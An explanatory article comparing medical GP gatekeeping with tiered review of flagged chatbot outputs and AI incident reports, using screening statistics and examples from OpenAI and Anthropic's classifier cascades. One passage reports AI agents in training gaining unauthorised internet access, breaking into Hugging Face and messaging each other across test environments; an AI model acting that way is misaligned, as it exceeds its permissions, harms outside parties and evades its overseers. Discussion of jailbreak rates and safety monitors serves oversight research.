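# Tiered Escalation of AI Incidents and Flagged Outputs, Compared with Medical Gatekeeping

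## How patients are referred and how AI cases are escalated

Tiered escalation is a way to handle more cases than experts can examine. Every case gets a quick first check, and only those that look serious or puzzling go to people with more training and more time. Health systems in many countries have long worked this way, with patients seeing a general practitioner (GP) before a hospital specialist. Companies that run AI chatbots have more recently built something similar, because their software flags far more conversations as possibly harmful than their experts could read.

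Doctors refer patients and AI companies usually escalate cases, but in both fields the case moves up one tier, so the word "referral" fits both. The *first line* is the person or program that sees every case first and decides whether it goes further, such as a GP or a program that scans chat messages for threats. *Specialist review* is the examination of the cases the first line sends on, by people or systems that are scarcer, more expensive and more expert.

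### Three tiers of medical care

A woman of sixty who has had a cough for two months, for example, goes to her GP, who works in *primary care*, the first point of contact for almost any complaint. The GP asks about her history and listens to her chest, and can then treat her, ask her to come back in two weeks, order an X-ray or refer her. Many visits end at this point, but her X-ray shows a shadow on one lung, so the GP writes to a lung specialist at the local hospital.

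The hospital specialist works in *secondary care*, with equipment and experience that the GP lacks. A scan and a tissue sample show a tumour close to a large blood vessel. Surgeons at the local hospital rarely operate on such tumours, so the specialist refers her again, to *tertiary care* at a specialised centre in a university hospital, where surgeons do so routinely. At each step there are fewer patients, each patient's care costs more and requires more expertise, and the doctor starts from what the previous one found.

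The upper boundary is unclear. *Best practice in the regulation and financing of tertiary care* (Lorenzoni, 2026) reviewed five countries for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. It treated defining tertiary care as a problem in its own right, made worse by fast-changing technology.

In some countries the woman could have skipped her GP and booked the lung specialist herself, which is called *direct access*. Under *gatekeeping*, patients can reach specialists only through the first line. *Impact of GP gatekeeping on quality of care, and health outcomes* (Sripa, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2019) explains gatekeeping as a response to a shortage of specialists and the need to control spending. If everyone with a persistent cough went straight to a lung clinic, the clinic would spend most of its day on people whom a GP could have treated,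 and the woman with the tumour would wait behind them.

Most rich countries now use some version of the rule. *Incentivising patient pathways in outpatient care* (Hämmerli, Milstein and Mueller, 2026) surveyed gatekeeping across the OECD and added case studies of six countries. Patients in more than three quarters of OECD countries mostly reach specialists through a GP, according to *OECD-Studie* (2026), a summary by Zi, the German physicians' research institute that helped to fund the survey. About 60 percent of the countries back the rule with financial rewards or penalties. Germany is still debating whether to adopt such a system.

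Zi reports that insured people respond more strongly to the threat of a loss than to the prospect of a gain, and many countries therefore charge patients extra for leaving the prescribed path rather than forbidding it. The rule is stricter in the Netherlands, where patients under most insurance schemes generally cannot get hospital care without a referral. Hämmerli and colleagues find that the results can also depend on how many GPs a country has, how it pays them, and whether patients have a *bypass route*, a way to reach specialist review without the first line's consent. Two countries that claim to have gatekeeping can therefore run quite different systems, which is one reason studies of its effects on cost and health are hard to compare.

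### Two streams of AI cases

AI companies face two streams of cases, and the streams differ in almost everything that matters to the design of a first line.

A *flagged output* is a model response, conversation or account that an automated check has marked as possibly harmful. Because the checks are automated, the number of flags grows with the number of users. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, states on its *Trust & transparency* page that from January to June 2026 it sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The center is the American nonprofit that collects such reports. The total is about 700 a day for one category of harm, and it includes only the cases that OpenAI reported to the center. The company does not give the number of flags behind them.

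An *AI incident* is an event, reported by a company, a user or an outsider, in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. People write incident reports one at a time, so there are few of them, and somebody has to check the claims in each one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, describes a large example. OpenAI was training AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in one weekend. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

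The same account describes an earlier opportunity in May, when a team at OpenAI noticed agents from separate test environments exchanging messages on an improvised board. The staff lacked the context to see that this was serious, and the volume of flags was not the obstacle. A first line for flagged outputs mainly has to cope with quantity, whereas a first line for incident reports has to recognise the importance of something that may never have happened before.

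### OpenAI's review process

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, posted on April 28, 2026, is the fullest public description of a tiered process for flagged outputs. It appeared within days of chief executive Sam Altman's apology to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge for OpenAI's failure to alert police to an account it had banned, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* recounts. A hypothetical user can illustrate how the process's four stages fit together. Over several weeks, he asks ChatGPT how to find a former colleague's home address, and then he begins to ask about knives.

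**Automated detection.** OpenAI lists several software tools that analyse what users write and how they behave. Classifiers sort content into categories such as "threat" or "no threat". Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Blocklists hold items that the company has already decided to stop. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem before they answer. Taken alone, the man's question about an address might pass all of these checks. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks show only in the pattern of a long conversation or across several conversations.

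When the software flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads it in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. Software can detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent. A crime novelist and a stalker, for example, may type the same sentence. The reviewer can dismiss the case, lower its priority, find that the user broke the rules, or send the case up for more detailed human review. If the breach warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to immediately close all of the user's accounts. Users can appeal.

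**In-depth investigation.** Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a further stage, which OpenAI keeps for "a limited subset of cases". Investigators assess the level of risk in each case against the same structured criteria, and psychologists and other behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI does not list the criteria in the post, so an outsider cannot tell how the man with the knives would score.

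**Police referral.** OpenAI alerts the police when a conversation points to a credible and imminent danger to other people, even if the user has not specified a target, a weapon and a time. Most cases do not reach the police, and most bans involve only the company and the user. Separately, if the software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager, OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their child's.

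OpenAI's process has changed quickly. Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, quoted the company's description from August 2025, in which one small team read the conversations, banned accounts and decided whether a case might go to the police. The separate stage of in-depth investigation appears only in the 2026 version. OpenAI may have added a tier or may have described an existing one for the first time; it is unclear from the two texts which. Automated systems will also begin to act on some cases themselves, in addition to sorting them for people to read. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that under changes announced on October 30, 2026, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account.

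A police referral can also pass through several agencies after it leaves the company. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, retells a news report that OpenAI linked to as evidence that referrals work. A Brazilian farmer was accused of talking with ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies, which would have left investigators to judge the case from only his side of the conversation.

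The table compares the patient's path with OpenAI's process. Rows are marked "loose" where the two differ enough that a lesson from medicine may not apply to AI.

| Stage | Medicine | OpenAI's process | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a case begins | A patient feels ill and asks for help | Software scans users' activity | Loose |
| Primary care | A GP examines each patient and treats many | Automated detection flags some activity and lets the rest pass | Loose |
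| Secondary care | A hospital specialist examines referred patients | Trained reviewers read flagged cases in context | Fairly close |
| Tertiary care | A specialised centre takes the rare and difficult cases | Investigators apply structured criteria, with expert help | Close |
| Beyond the tiers | No regular counterpart | Police referral | Loose |

### Four measures of a check

Doctors judge a screening test by four numbers, which also apply to any first stage of review. Suppose a program checks 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are serious and 980 are harmless, and flags 67 of the 1,000.

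| | Flagged | Let pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

- **Base rate** is the share of all cases that are serious before any check: 20 of 1,000, or 2 percent.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of serious cases that the check catches: 18 of 20, or 90 percent.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless cases that it correctly lets pass: 931 of 980, or 95 percent.
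- **Yield** is the share of referred cases that turn out to be serious: 18 of 67, or about 27 percent. Medical writers call it the positive predictive value.

The two serious conversations that slipped through are *under-referral*, and the 49 harmless ones that a reviewer must now read are *over-referral*. The program sounds accurate, at 90 and 95 percent, yet nearly three of every four flags are false alarms. Harmless conversations outnumber serious ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the few serious ones. The general relation is:

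yield = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If only one conversation in 1,000 were serious, the same program would have a yield below 2 percent, and a reviewer would read more than 50 false alarms for each real case. The base rate matters as much in medicine. A cough is a weaker sign of cancer in a GP's waiting room than in a lung clinic, because GPs have already sorted the clinic's patients. Each tier's yield becomes the base rate for the tier above, so a specialist can justify spending an hour on a case that would not have justified five minutes at the start.

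Companies rarely publish all four numbers, and the ones they do publish are easy to confuse. In November 2026 OpenAI released a program that detects images of child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the company's estimate that the new tool would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing one and find roughly the same number of abusive images. For every 100 images the old tool flags, the new one would flag 52 with about as many true cases among them, so each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be right. Sensitivity stays roughly level, while specificity and yield rise. But the estimate doesn't include the actual share of flags that are correct. That share could have doubled from 5 to 10 percent or from 40 to 80 percent, and reviewers would see a much larger proportion of false flags in the first case.

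Three outside companies also tested the program, and Newsroom America reports one result from each. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is a yield for those flags only. SafetyKit found that the program detected 90 percent of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which is a sensitivity for one kind of image. At invideo AI, 25 percent of flagged cases led to a ban, which resembles a yield but also depends on the company's rules for banning people. The three figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

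### The evidence on each side

Medicine has a large literature on gatekeeping but very few experiments. Sripa and colleagues found 4,899 studies in a database search up to September 2017, and 25 met their criteria. Only one of the 25 was a randomised trial, which assigns patients to groups by chance. Another 21 were observational, meaning that researchers compared patients under gatekeeping with patients who had direct access, but did not decide who got which. These comparisons can mislead because patients in the two groups may differ in income or type of insurance, and health plans with gatekeeping may also pay their doctors differently, so a gap in costs or survival may not come from gatekeeping.

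The studies measured such different things that Sripa and colleagues could not pool their results. Seventeen came from the United States, whose insurance system is unusual. Most of the studies counted visits, screenings or other steps in care, and few followed patients' health. The evidence is therefore better on how gatekeeping changes the way patients move through care than on whether it improves their health.

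There is much less direct evidence on AI escalation, and most of it comes from the companies that run the systems. OpenAI's April post describes the stages of its process but not how many cases enter each one or how many reviewers dismiss. In October the company added one figure, more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that it did not give the number of conversations behind the referrals, the countries and agencies that received them, the arrests or charges that followed, or the total for any earlier quarter. Without outcomes, nobody outside the company can calculate the yield of the referrals. Sensitivity is even harder to calculate because it requires a count of the dangerous users the process missed.

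OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The report is to include "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company has not said which measures it will publish or committed to counting account bans or the chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

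## Deciding whether to screen cases before experts see them

A company with more cases than its experts can read could still let some kinds of case skip first-line screening and go straight to the experts. AI companies have published almost nothing to help with this choice, so the best evidence comes from health systems that required a GP's referral to see a specialist, dropped the requirement, or charged patients who ignored it.

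### Visits, spending and satisfaction

The only randomised trial in the review by Sripa and colleagues followed patients of a public hospital. For every 100 patients, the group that needed a referral reduced its use of care by 57 specialist visits and 14 hospital stays a year more than the group with direct access. The reviewers rated the trial at high risk of selective reporting, in which researchers publish only some of the outcomes they measured.

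Total visits can rise even when specialist visits fall. In one American comparison, adults in plans with gatekeeping made 33 percent more visits to GPs and specialists combined than adults in a plan with direct access. Gatekeeping itself adds some visits, because a patient who needs a specialist has to see two doctors instead of one.

Studies of gatekeeping's effect on spending have conflicting results. Sripa and colleagues cite an earlier review in which spending was 6 to 80 percent lower under gatekeeping, but also list single studies in which it was higher. *Gatekeeping or Provider Choice for Sustainable Health Systems?* (Ntais, Kontodimopoulos and Talias, 2024) describes a Swiss study, which is in the last row of the table.

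| Who | Spending under gatekeeping |
|---|---|
| American adults with private insurance | $1,835 a year, against $1,959 with direct access |
| Another group of American adults | 29 percent higher |
| American adults, doctors' services only | 4 percent higher |
| American children who switched to a gatekeeping plan | Fell from $486 to $180 |
| Patients in Bavaria | €9.65 lower per patient |
| Insured people in Switzerland | 8 percent lower |

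Part of the conflict comes from differences in who joins each plan. In one American survey, children in gatekeeping plans cost more than other children, but the researchers calculated that they would have cost 4 percent less if the two groups had been alike. The Swiss researchers tried to separate real savings from differences in membership and estimated that gatekeeping would save 15 to 19 percent per person.

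Countries with gatekeeping spend about the same share of national income on health as those without it, according to Sripa and colleagues. Where they do spend less, the low spending may have led to gatekeeping. Ntais and colleagues cite the argument that gatekeeping developed in countries where health care was already scarce. The OECD review that Zi summarised found that gatekeeping can raise spending on primary care without a clear effect on total health spending.

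Sripa and colleagues found that women in gatekeeping plans had more breast and cervical screening, probably because a regular GP has chances to suggest it. A program that scans chat messages offers users no such benefit. Patients tend to be less satisfied under gatekeeping, particularly when a GP refuses to refer them, as Ntais and colleagues point out. In an American survey, primary care doctors thought gatekeeping controlled costs and helped preventive care but led to worse decisions about hospital stays, tests, specialists and medicines.

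### How often generalists name the right disease

Two studies in the review cast doubt on gatekeepers' competence. *Does the gatekeeper model work in hand surgery?* (Hartzell, Shahbazian and colleagues, 2013) found that gatekeepers in the United States diagnosed 31 percent of cases correctly. *Are Grampian general practitioners good gatekeepers for access to emergency general surgical care?* (Mitchell and Keenan, 2008) found that general practitioners in a region of north-east Scotland diagnosed 43.6 percent correctly.

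These figures are poor, but a GP can refer the right patients without diagnosing them correctly. A GP who suspects appendicitis in a patient with a perforated ulcer is still right to send them to a surgeon. Surgeons can also check diagnoses only for the patients who reach them, so the percentages leave out everyone a GP treated or sent home. Finding out whether GPs hold back serious cases would require data on those patients.

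A wrong label does more damage when it determines where the case goes. Suppose a program labels a conversation as self-harm when the user is threatening his wife. The error does little harm if one team reads all flagged conversations, but if the label sends the case to a team that handles only self-harm, the people who assess threats may never see it.

### What happened when the rule changed

Comparisons between health plans or countries don't establish whether gatekeeping caused the difference. In three cases the rules changed, so researchers can compare the same system before and after the change.

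Harvard Vanguard Medical Associates, a large American group practice, had required referrals for more than 25 years when it dropped the rule on April 1, 1998. In *Leaving gatekeeping behind*, Ferris, Chang and colleagues (2001) counted visits by random groups of 10,000 adult members over the three years before the change and the 18 months after it. Members made an average of 0.78 specialist visits per six months in both periods. Their visits to primary care doctors fell from 1.21 to 1.19 per six months, or one fewer visit for every 50 members. Sripa and colleagues count this study as evidence that patients visit GPs more under gatekeeping, despite the small difference.

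The mix of specialist visits changed more than the number. First visits rose from 24.7 to 28.2 percent of the total, an increase of roughly 270 visits per 10,000 members every six months, and follow-up visits fell by about as much. For low back pain, first visits rose from 26.6 to 32.9 percent of the total.

Several features of the practice may have kept the effect small. It received a fixed sum per member, so extra visits brought in no extra money. Members had been used to asking their GP first for 25 years. And if specialists were fully booked both before and after direct access began, visits could not have risen much, and any extra demand would have lengthened waits instead. Ntais and colleagues also note that chronically ill children were an exception, seeing specialists more often once they had direct access.

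France moved in the opposite direction in 2005. Patients choose a regular doctor, usually a GP, and pay more out of pocket if they see a specialist without that doctor's referral. *Gatekeeping and the Utilization of Physician Services in France* (Dumontet, Buchmueller and colleagues, 2017) used insurance claims from 2000 to 2008 and found that specialist visits had been rising before the reform and fell after it, mainly because fewer patients referred themselves. Visits also fell in specialties that patients could still consult directly for certain treatments, and the paper suggests that patients had not understood these exceptions. The visit counts do not show how many of the visits patients gave up were unnecessary.

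Japan lets patients go to any hospital, but since April 2016 it has required the largest hospitals to charge at least 5,000 yen for a first visit without a referral. The government extended the rule to medium-sized hospitals in 2018 and to smaller ones in 2020. The fee raised the cost of such a visit for a typical patient from about 850 to 5,850 yen. *Changes in Referral Rates After the Mandate of Charging Additional Fees* (Iba, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2026) covers 405,087 first visits to 19 hospitals in one prefecture, using four hospitals outside the rule as a comparison.

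| Hospitals | Fee required from | Change in share of first visits with a referral |
|---|---|---|
| University-type hospital (one) | 2016 | Down 3.64 percentage points |
| 500 beds or more (two) | 2016 | Up 5.10 points |
| 400 to 499 beds (five) | 2018 | Up 4.49 points |
| 200 to 399 beds (seven) | 2020 | No significant change |

A nearly sevenfold price increase therefore shifted about one first visit in 20, and only at some hospitals. The university-type hospital already received more than half of its new patients by referral, so that share had less room to rise. At the hospitals with 400 to 499 beds, the share also rose by 3.54 percentage points in April 2016, two years before they had to charge the fee. Patients there may have reacted to news of the fee without knowing which hospitals it covered, as French patients seem to have done.

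Iba and colleagues also give raw visit counts. At the two hospitals with 500 beds or more, monthly first visits without a referral fell from about 125 to 82 per hospital, while first visits with a referral fell only from 109 to 105. This is the change the government wanted, but the later period includes the pandemic, and the number of people in the insurance scheme fell by more than a quarter during the study. It remains unclear whether the patients who stayed away were better or worse off.

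### The dispute over cancer survival

The most serious criticism of gatekeeping is that it delays cancer diagnosis. Harris and Taylor (2018) calculate in *How health system factors affect primary care practitioners' decisions to refer patients* that a British GP sees an average of only 7.5 new cancers a year. Early symptoms also often look like those of minor illnesses.

In *A differentiated approach to referrals from general practice to support early cancer diagnosis*, Vedsted and Olesen (2015) cite their earlier comparison of 19 European countries, in which those with strong gatekeeping had the lowest one-year cancer survival. Among patients diagnosed between 1995 and 1999, survival differed by 5 to 7 percentage points between types of system. They suspect that GPs in the countries with strong gatekeeping had become too reluctant to refer, and that patients waited too long for tests. Sometimes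 a GP could not order a scan without first referring the patient to a specialist, which they call double gatekeeping.

Critics object that countries with gatekeeping also differ from the others in their hospitals, their wealth and how they record deaths, and that a comparison of national averages cannot separate these causes. One-year survival can also be misleading. If doctors find a tumour six months earlier but the patient still dies on the same day, her recorded survival is six months longer. Louisa Polak, an English GP, objected in a published letter to the idea that GPs simply ration care. She argued that most GPs weigh the likely benefit of a test against its harms for each patient, and that cost is a very secondary concern.

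Gatekeeping also varies in strictness. In *How the probability of presentation to a primary care clinician correlates with cancer survival*, Harris, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave four written cases to 78 primary care doctors in 14 countries and asked how likely each patient would be to see a GP first. The correlation between that likelihood and national one-year cancer survival was −0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a margin of error that included zero. But for lung cancer it was −0.57, meaning survival was clearly worse in countries where patients tended to see a GP first.

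This result weakens the case against gatekeeping but doesn't settle it. Patients may see a GP first out of habit even where they could book a specialist directly, so Harris, Frey and colleagues measured something slightly different from the referral rule. With only 14 countries, they could easily have missed a real link of moderate size.

How GPs handle a case may matter more than whether patients must see a GP first. Cancer Research UK's *Could changes to primary care help improve cancer survival* (2015) describes an international study in which GPs read about five patients with possible cancer. British GPs were less ready than GPs in the other countries to order tests or refer the patient at the first appointment. In four of the five cases, the differences in readiness between countries matched the differences in cancer survival.

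Delay can also arise before the patient reaches the GP or after the GP has referred her. Sripa and colleagues report that, after one or two consultations, GPs in England referred nearly three quarters of the cancer patients who visited them, but only about 60 percent of those referred saw a specialist within two weeks. *Comparative study of lung cancer care and survival outcomes across the Nordic countries* links Finland's strong gatekeeping to longer waits for a diagnosis, but in 2023, 35 percent of Finnish patients waited more than two weeks to see a primary care doctor. These waits come from a shortage of appointments as much as from the gatekeeping rule.

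Studies that follow individual patients avoid some of the problems of comparing countries. *Use of the English urgent referral pathway for suspected cancer and mortality* (Møller, Gildea and colleagues, 2015) followed 215,284 cancer patients from 8,049 English practices for up to four years. An urgent referral leads to a specialist or a test within two weeks, and practices differ widely in how often they make one. Compared with patients from practices with intermediate use, those from the practices that used urgent referral least (37 percent of all patients) had a 7 percent higher death rate, and those from the practices that used it most had a 4 percent lower rate.

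Møller and colleagues also measured each practice's yield, the share of its urgently referred patients who had cancer. Yield was about 8 percent in the lowest third of practices and 17 percent in the highest, but it made no difference to cancer patients' mortality. Judging first-line reviewers by yield alone could therefore reward them for something that does not improve outcomes.

The study has limits. Practices that refer often may be better in other ways, and earlier diagnosis lengthens measured survival even when it does not postpone death. Breast cancer, which English doctors often find through screening, did not fit the pattern. All the patients were also subject to gatekeeping, so the study shows that how GPs use their power to refer matters, but not what would happen if patients no longer needed a referral.

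*Concordance with urgent referral guidelines in patients presenting with any of six 'alarm' features* shows how often GPs, as the first line, did not refer patients urgently. Of 48,715 patients who went to their GP with warning signs such as rectal bleeding, 19,670 received an urgent referral within two weeks and 29,045 did not.

| | Cancer within a year | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent referral | 1,950 | 17,720 | 19,670 |
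| No urgent referral | 1,047 | 27,998 | 29,045 |
| Total | 2,997 | 45,718 | 48,715 |

GPs urgently referred 65 percent of the patients who had cancer (the sensitivity), and 9.9 percent of the patients they urgently referred had cancer (the yield). Of the patients without an urgent referral, 1,047 had cancer. That is 3.6 percent, which is above the 3 percent risk at which English guidance now advises referral. Some of the 1,047 may have had a routine referral or other tests, so they were not necessarily all missed. But finding them through urgent referral would have required 28 referrals per cancer, compared with ten for the patients whom GPs did refer.

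Denmark responded to its poor cancer survival figures by keeping the GP as gatekeeper and opening more routes to diagnosis. It introduced urgent referral for specific warning signs in 2008, but Vedsted and Olesen report that only 40 to 45 percent of cancer patients are referred this way, because many have vague symptoms or none on the official list. A GP can now send a patient who is clearly ill for no obvious reason to a diagnostic centre after a standard set of tests, sometimes on little more than a gut feeling. Between 15 and 20 percent of these patients turn out to have cancer. When symptoms are vague and the risk is low, the GP can order fast tests directly. In a randomised Danish study, giving GPs direct access to CT scans for suspected lung cancer did not increase the number of scans.

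Human reviewers at an AI company could need a similar route for conversations that they find disturbing but that fit none of the listed categories. If the process accepted only listed warning signs, reviewers would have no way to escalate these conversations.

### Why the same rule works better in some places

Hämmerli and colleagues single out the supply of GPs as one factor. It matters partly because a referral rule does not add doctors. Zi stresses that fewer specialist visits do not automatically shorten waiting times, which depend mainly on how many GPs and specialists are available.

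Innocenti, McCormick and Nicodemo (2025), in *Gatekeeping in primary care*, explain how supply and incentives work together. In their model, a GP sees only an imperfect sign of how ill a patient is and estimates the probability *s* that the illness is severe. Referral costs *c*, the price of the specialist's test. A severely ill patient gains *z* from specialist treatment but only *g* from the GP's. Keeping the patient in primary care therefore saves *c* and loses, on average, *s* × (*z* − *g*). The two are equal at

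*s* = *c* ÷ (*z* − *g*)

and the health system does best if GPs refer everyone above that point. If a test costs £100 and specialist treatment is worth £2,000 more to a severely ill patient, for example, GPs should refer anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of severe illness.

Real GPs have reasons to refer more than that. Treating a patient takes time, whereas in the model a referral takes none, and patients prefer GPs who refer readily. If an area gains GPs, each has fewer patients and can treat a larger share of them without referring. If the same number of GPs work in more practices, the practices compete harder for patients and refer more.

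The predictions broadly fit English data from 2004 to 2011. In deprived areas, more GPs led to fewer referrals and fewer planned hospital admissions, with a weaker effect in prosperous areas. Areas with more practices had more referrals and more planned admissions. GPs choose where to work, which could distort the comparison, so Innocenti and colleagues used a statistical method designed to isolate changes in GP supply that do not come from those choices. They also cite a Norwegian study that found no fall in referrals as the number of GPs grew, and warn that fewer referrals can mean more missed illness.

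How GPs are paid can affect how carefully they examine patients. *GPs remuneration and incentives* (2025), a report by Norway's national public health institute (FHI), found that the GPs with the highest hourly earnings hold more and shorter consultations. Zi recommends combining pay for each registered patient, whether or not the patient visits, with pay for each contact. Pay per registered patient gives GPs no reason to rush consultations, and adding pay per contact gives them a reason to see patients at all.

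Patients who can pay often bypass gatekeeping. Greenfield, Foley and Majeed (2016), in *Rethinking primary care's gatekeeper role*, describe British patients who use private consultants to avoid the public system, and report that France's financial incentives worsened access to specialists, particularly for poorer people. But they cite European evidence that gatekeeping reduces inequality overall, because without it better-off patients use specialists more. Letting patients pay to bypass gatekeeping therefore undoes some of its fairness without helping the patients most likely to need a bypass.

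### Which conditions an AI company meets

The medical evidence favours a compulsory first line where experts are scarce and most cases do not need them. The first line also needs enough time for each case and no reason to hold back serious ones. It must escalate suspicious cases quickly, even if most prove harmless, and allow people it wrongly turned away to return.

A large AI company clearly meets the scarcity condition for flagged outputs, because no team of investigators could read every conversation its software flags. Incident reports are far fewer, so a company could let its specialists read every report from, say, a security researcher or a hospital, and have first-line reviewers screen the rest. Harvard Vanguard's experience suggests that direct access need not overwhelm the experts, although strangers filling in an online form lack its members' long habit of restraint.

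Time per case is harder to judge. Software can scan every message, so any shortage of time would be among the human reviewers who read what it flags. In the English model, busy GPs refer more patients because referring is quicker. Busy reviewers might instead escalate fewer cases if dismissing one takes a click and escalating it takes a written explanation. Unlike in medicine, there would be no patient to complain about a dismissed case. OpenAI has not published how many reviewers it employs, how long they spend on a case or how it judges their work.

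The company's incentives are mixed as well. It pays for every hour of investigation, and if it reports a paying customer to the police, it can lose that customer and some of the trust of others. A missed case mostly hurts someone outside the company, at least until it reaches the newspapers or a court. A health insurer that pays for specialist care has a similar motive to hold cases back, but its patients can object when their treatment isn't what they expected.

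The two streams of cases differ most on the last condition. A GP can send home a patient with a cough because the patient will probably come back if it persists, and Vedsted and Olesen describe GPs who use time in this way as a diagnostic test. A user who is planning an attack does not want to reach a specialist. If software misses him once, it can still flag him when he writes again, but only while he keeps using the same chatbot. Someone who reports an incident does want an expert to look at it, and can try again if the first line dismisses the report, provided the company tells them it was dismissed.

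## Screening model outputs automatically before review

AI companies screen chatbot conversations with a *cascade* of checks. A fast program that uses little computing power scans everything, a slower and more accurate one examines only what the first one flags, and people read what the second one flags.

### How errors add up

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day, each a user's message and the reply, and 100 of them are serious. Stage one passes 1 million exchanges to stage two, including 95 of the 100 serious ones, so nearly all the exchanges it passes on are harmless. Stage two catches 90 percent of those 95 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones.

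| | Serious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Sent on by stage one | 95 | 999,905 | 1,000,000 |
| Sent to people by stage two | 85.5 | about 1,000 | about 1,085 |

People receive about 1,085 cases a day, of which 85.5 on average, or 7.9 percent, are serious. At five minutes a case, reading them takes about 90 hours a day. The cascade misses 14.5 serious exchanges a day, five at stage one and 9.5 at stage two. The company would not know about them unless it checked a sample of what the programs dismissed.

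A serious exchange has to get through both stages to reach a person, so the sensitivities multiply:

overall sensitivity = sensitivity of stage one × sensitivity of stage two on what it receives

Here that is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent. Even a perfect stage two could not raise the total above 95 percent. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) applies the same limit to website security. A commercial scanner lists possible weaknesses in a site, and a language model then judges whether each one is real, based on how the site responds when the scanner's request is repeated. The model cannot find a weakness that the scanner missed. It is useful for discarding false alarms while losing as few real weaknesses as possible.

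The two kinds of error at stage one therefore have very different consequences. A false alarm triggers one run of stage two, and only one false alarm in 1,000 reaches a person. A miss is final, because no later stage examines that exchange. The cascade in the example works even though stage one raises more than 10,000 false alarms for every serious exchange it catches. With that many false alarms, stage one would be useless if it blocked users or called the police on its own.

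The company could also drop stage one and run stage two on everything. It would then catch 90 serious exchanges instead of 85.5, but people would receive about 10,000 false alarms a day and the yield would fall below 1 percent. Stage two, the more expensive program, would also have to run ten times as often.

This comparison assumes that stage two makes errors at the same rate on any set of exchanges, which is unlikely. The harmless exchanges that stage one sends on look suspicious, such as a crime novelist's questions about poison, so stage two will probably flag them more often than ordinary chats about recipes. If it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of these instead of 0.1 percent, people would receive about 5,085 cases and the yield would fall to 1.7 percent. A company therefore has to test stage two on the exchanges that stage one sends it.

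### How the yield depends on the base rate

In the example, one exchange in 100,000 is serious at the start, about one in 10,500 after stage one, and about one in 13 among those that reach people. The final figure depends heavily on the starting one. In the table, both programs stay the same and only the number of serious exchanges among the 10 million changes.

| Serious exchanges a day | Cases people receive | Yield | Serious exchanges missed |
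|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,008 | 0.8% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1,085 | 7.9% | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,855 | 46% | 145 |
| 10,000 | 9,549 | 90% | 1,450 |

The number of false alarms stays at about 1,000 in every row because the number of harmless exchanges hardly changes. The yield can therefore fall because serious cases have become rarer, even if the software works as well as before. A rising yield can also hide a growing problem. If a wave of copycat threats raised the number of serious exchanges from 100 to 1,000 a day, nearly half of the cases sent to reviewers would be real, but the software would miss ten times as many threats.

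OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July, gives real base rates. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last reply in each with one from the new model, and used software to label the results. It forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment and about 70 its rules on sexual content. At these rates, the cascade in the example would have a yield of about 42 percent for harassment and 86 percent for sexual content.

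Most of these breaches are far less serious than a planned attack, which is presumably much rarer. OpenAI also warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. If the labelling software wrongly marked one reply in 10,000 as harassment, it would produce ten false violations per 100,000 replies, which is more than the forecast total.

### Anthropic's two-stage cascade

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has the most fully documented cascade. Its Constitutional Classifiers are programs designed to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

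Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent. But they added 23.7 percent to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The team first replaced separate checks on the user's message and Claude's reply with a single classifier that assesses the reply in the context of the message. Testers found it harder to defeat, but it took 50 percent more computation to run. To reduce the computation, the team put a smaller model in front of it as the first stage.

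Stage one costs about a third as much per exchange as stage two and sends on about 10 percent of traffic. Exchanges it flags go to stage two instead of being refused, so the team could use a weaker model and set it to flag the vast majority of known attacks, even though this causes many false alarms. Anthropic compares the handoff to escalating a request to a manager.

Cunningham and colleagues report that stage one accounts for about 77 percent of the cascade's cost. The figure follows from the other two. Let one stage-two check cost 1 unit:

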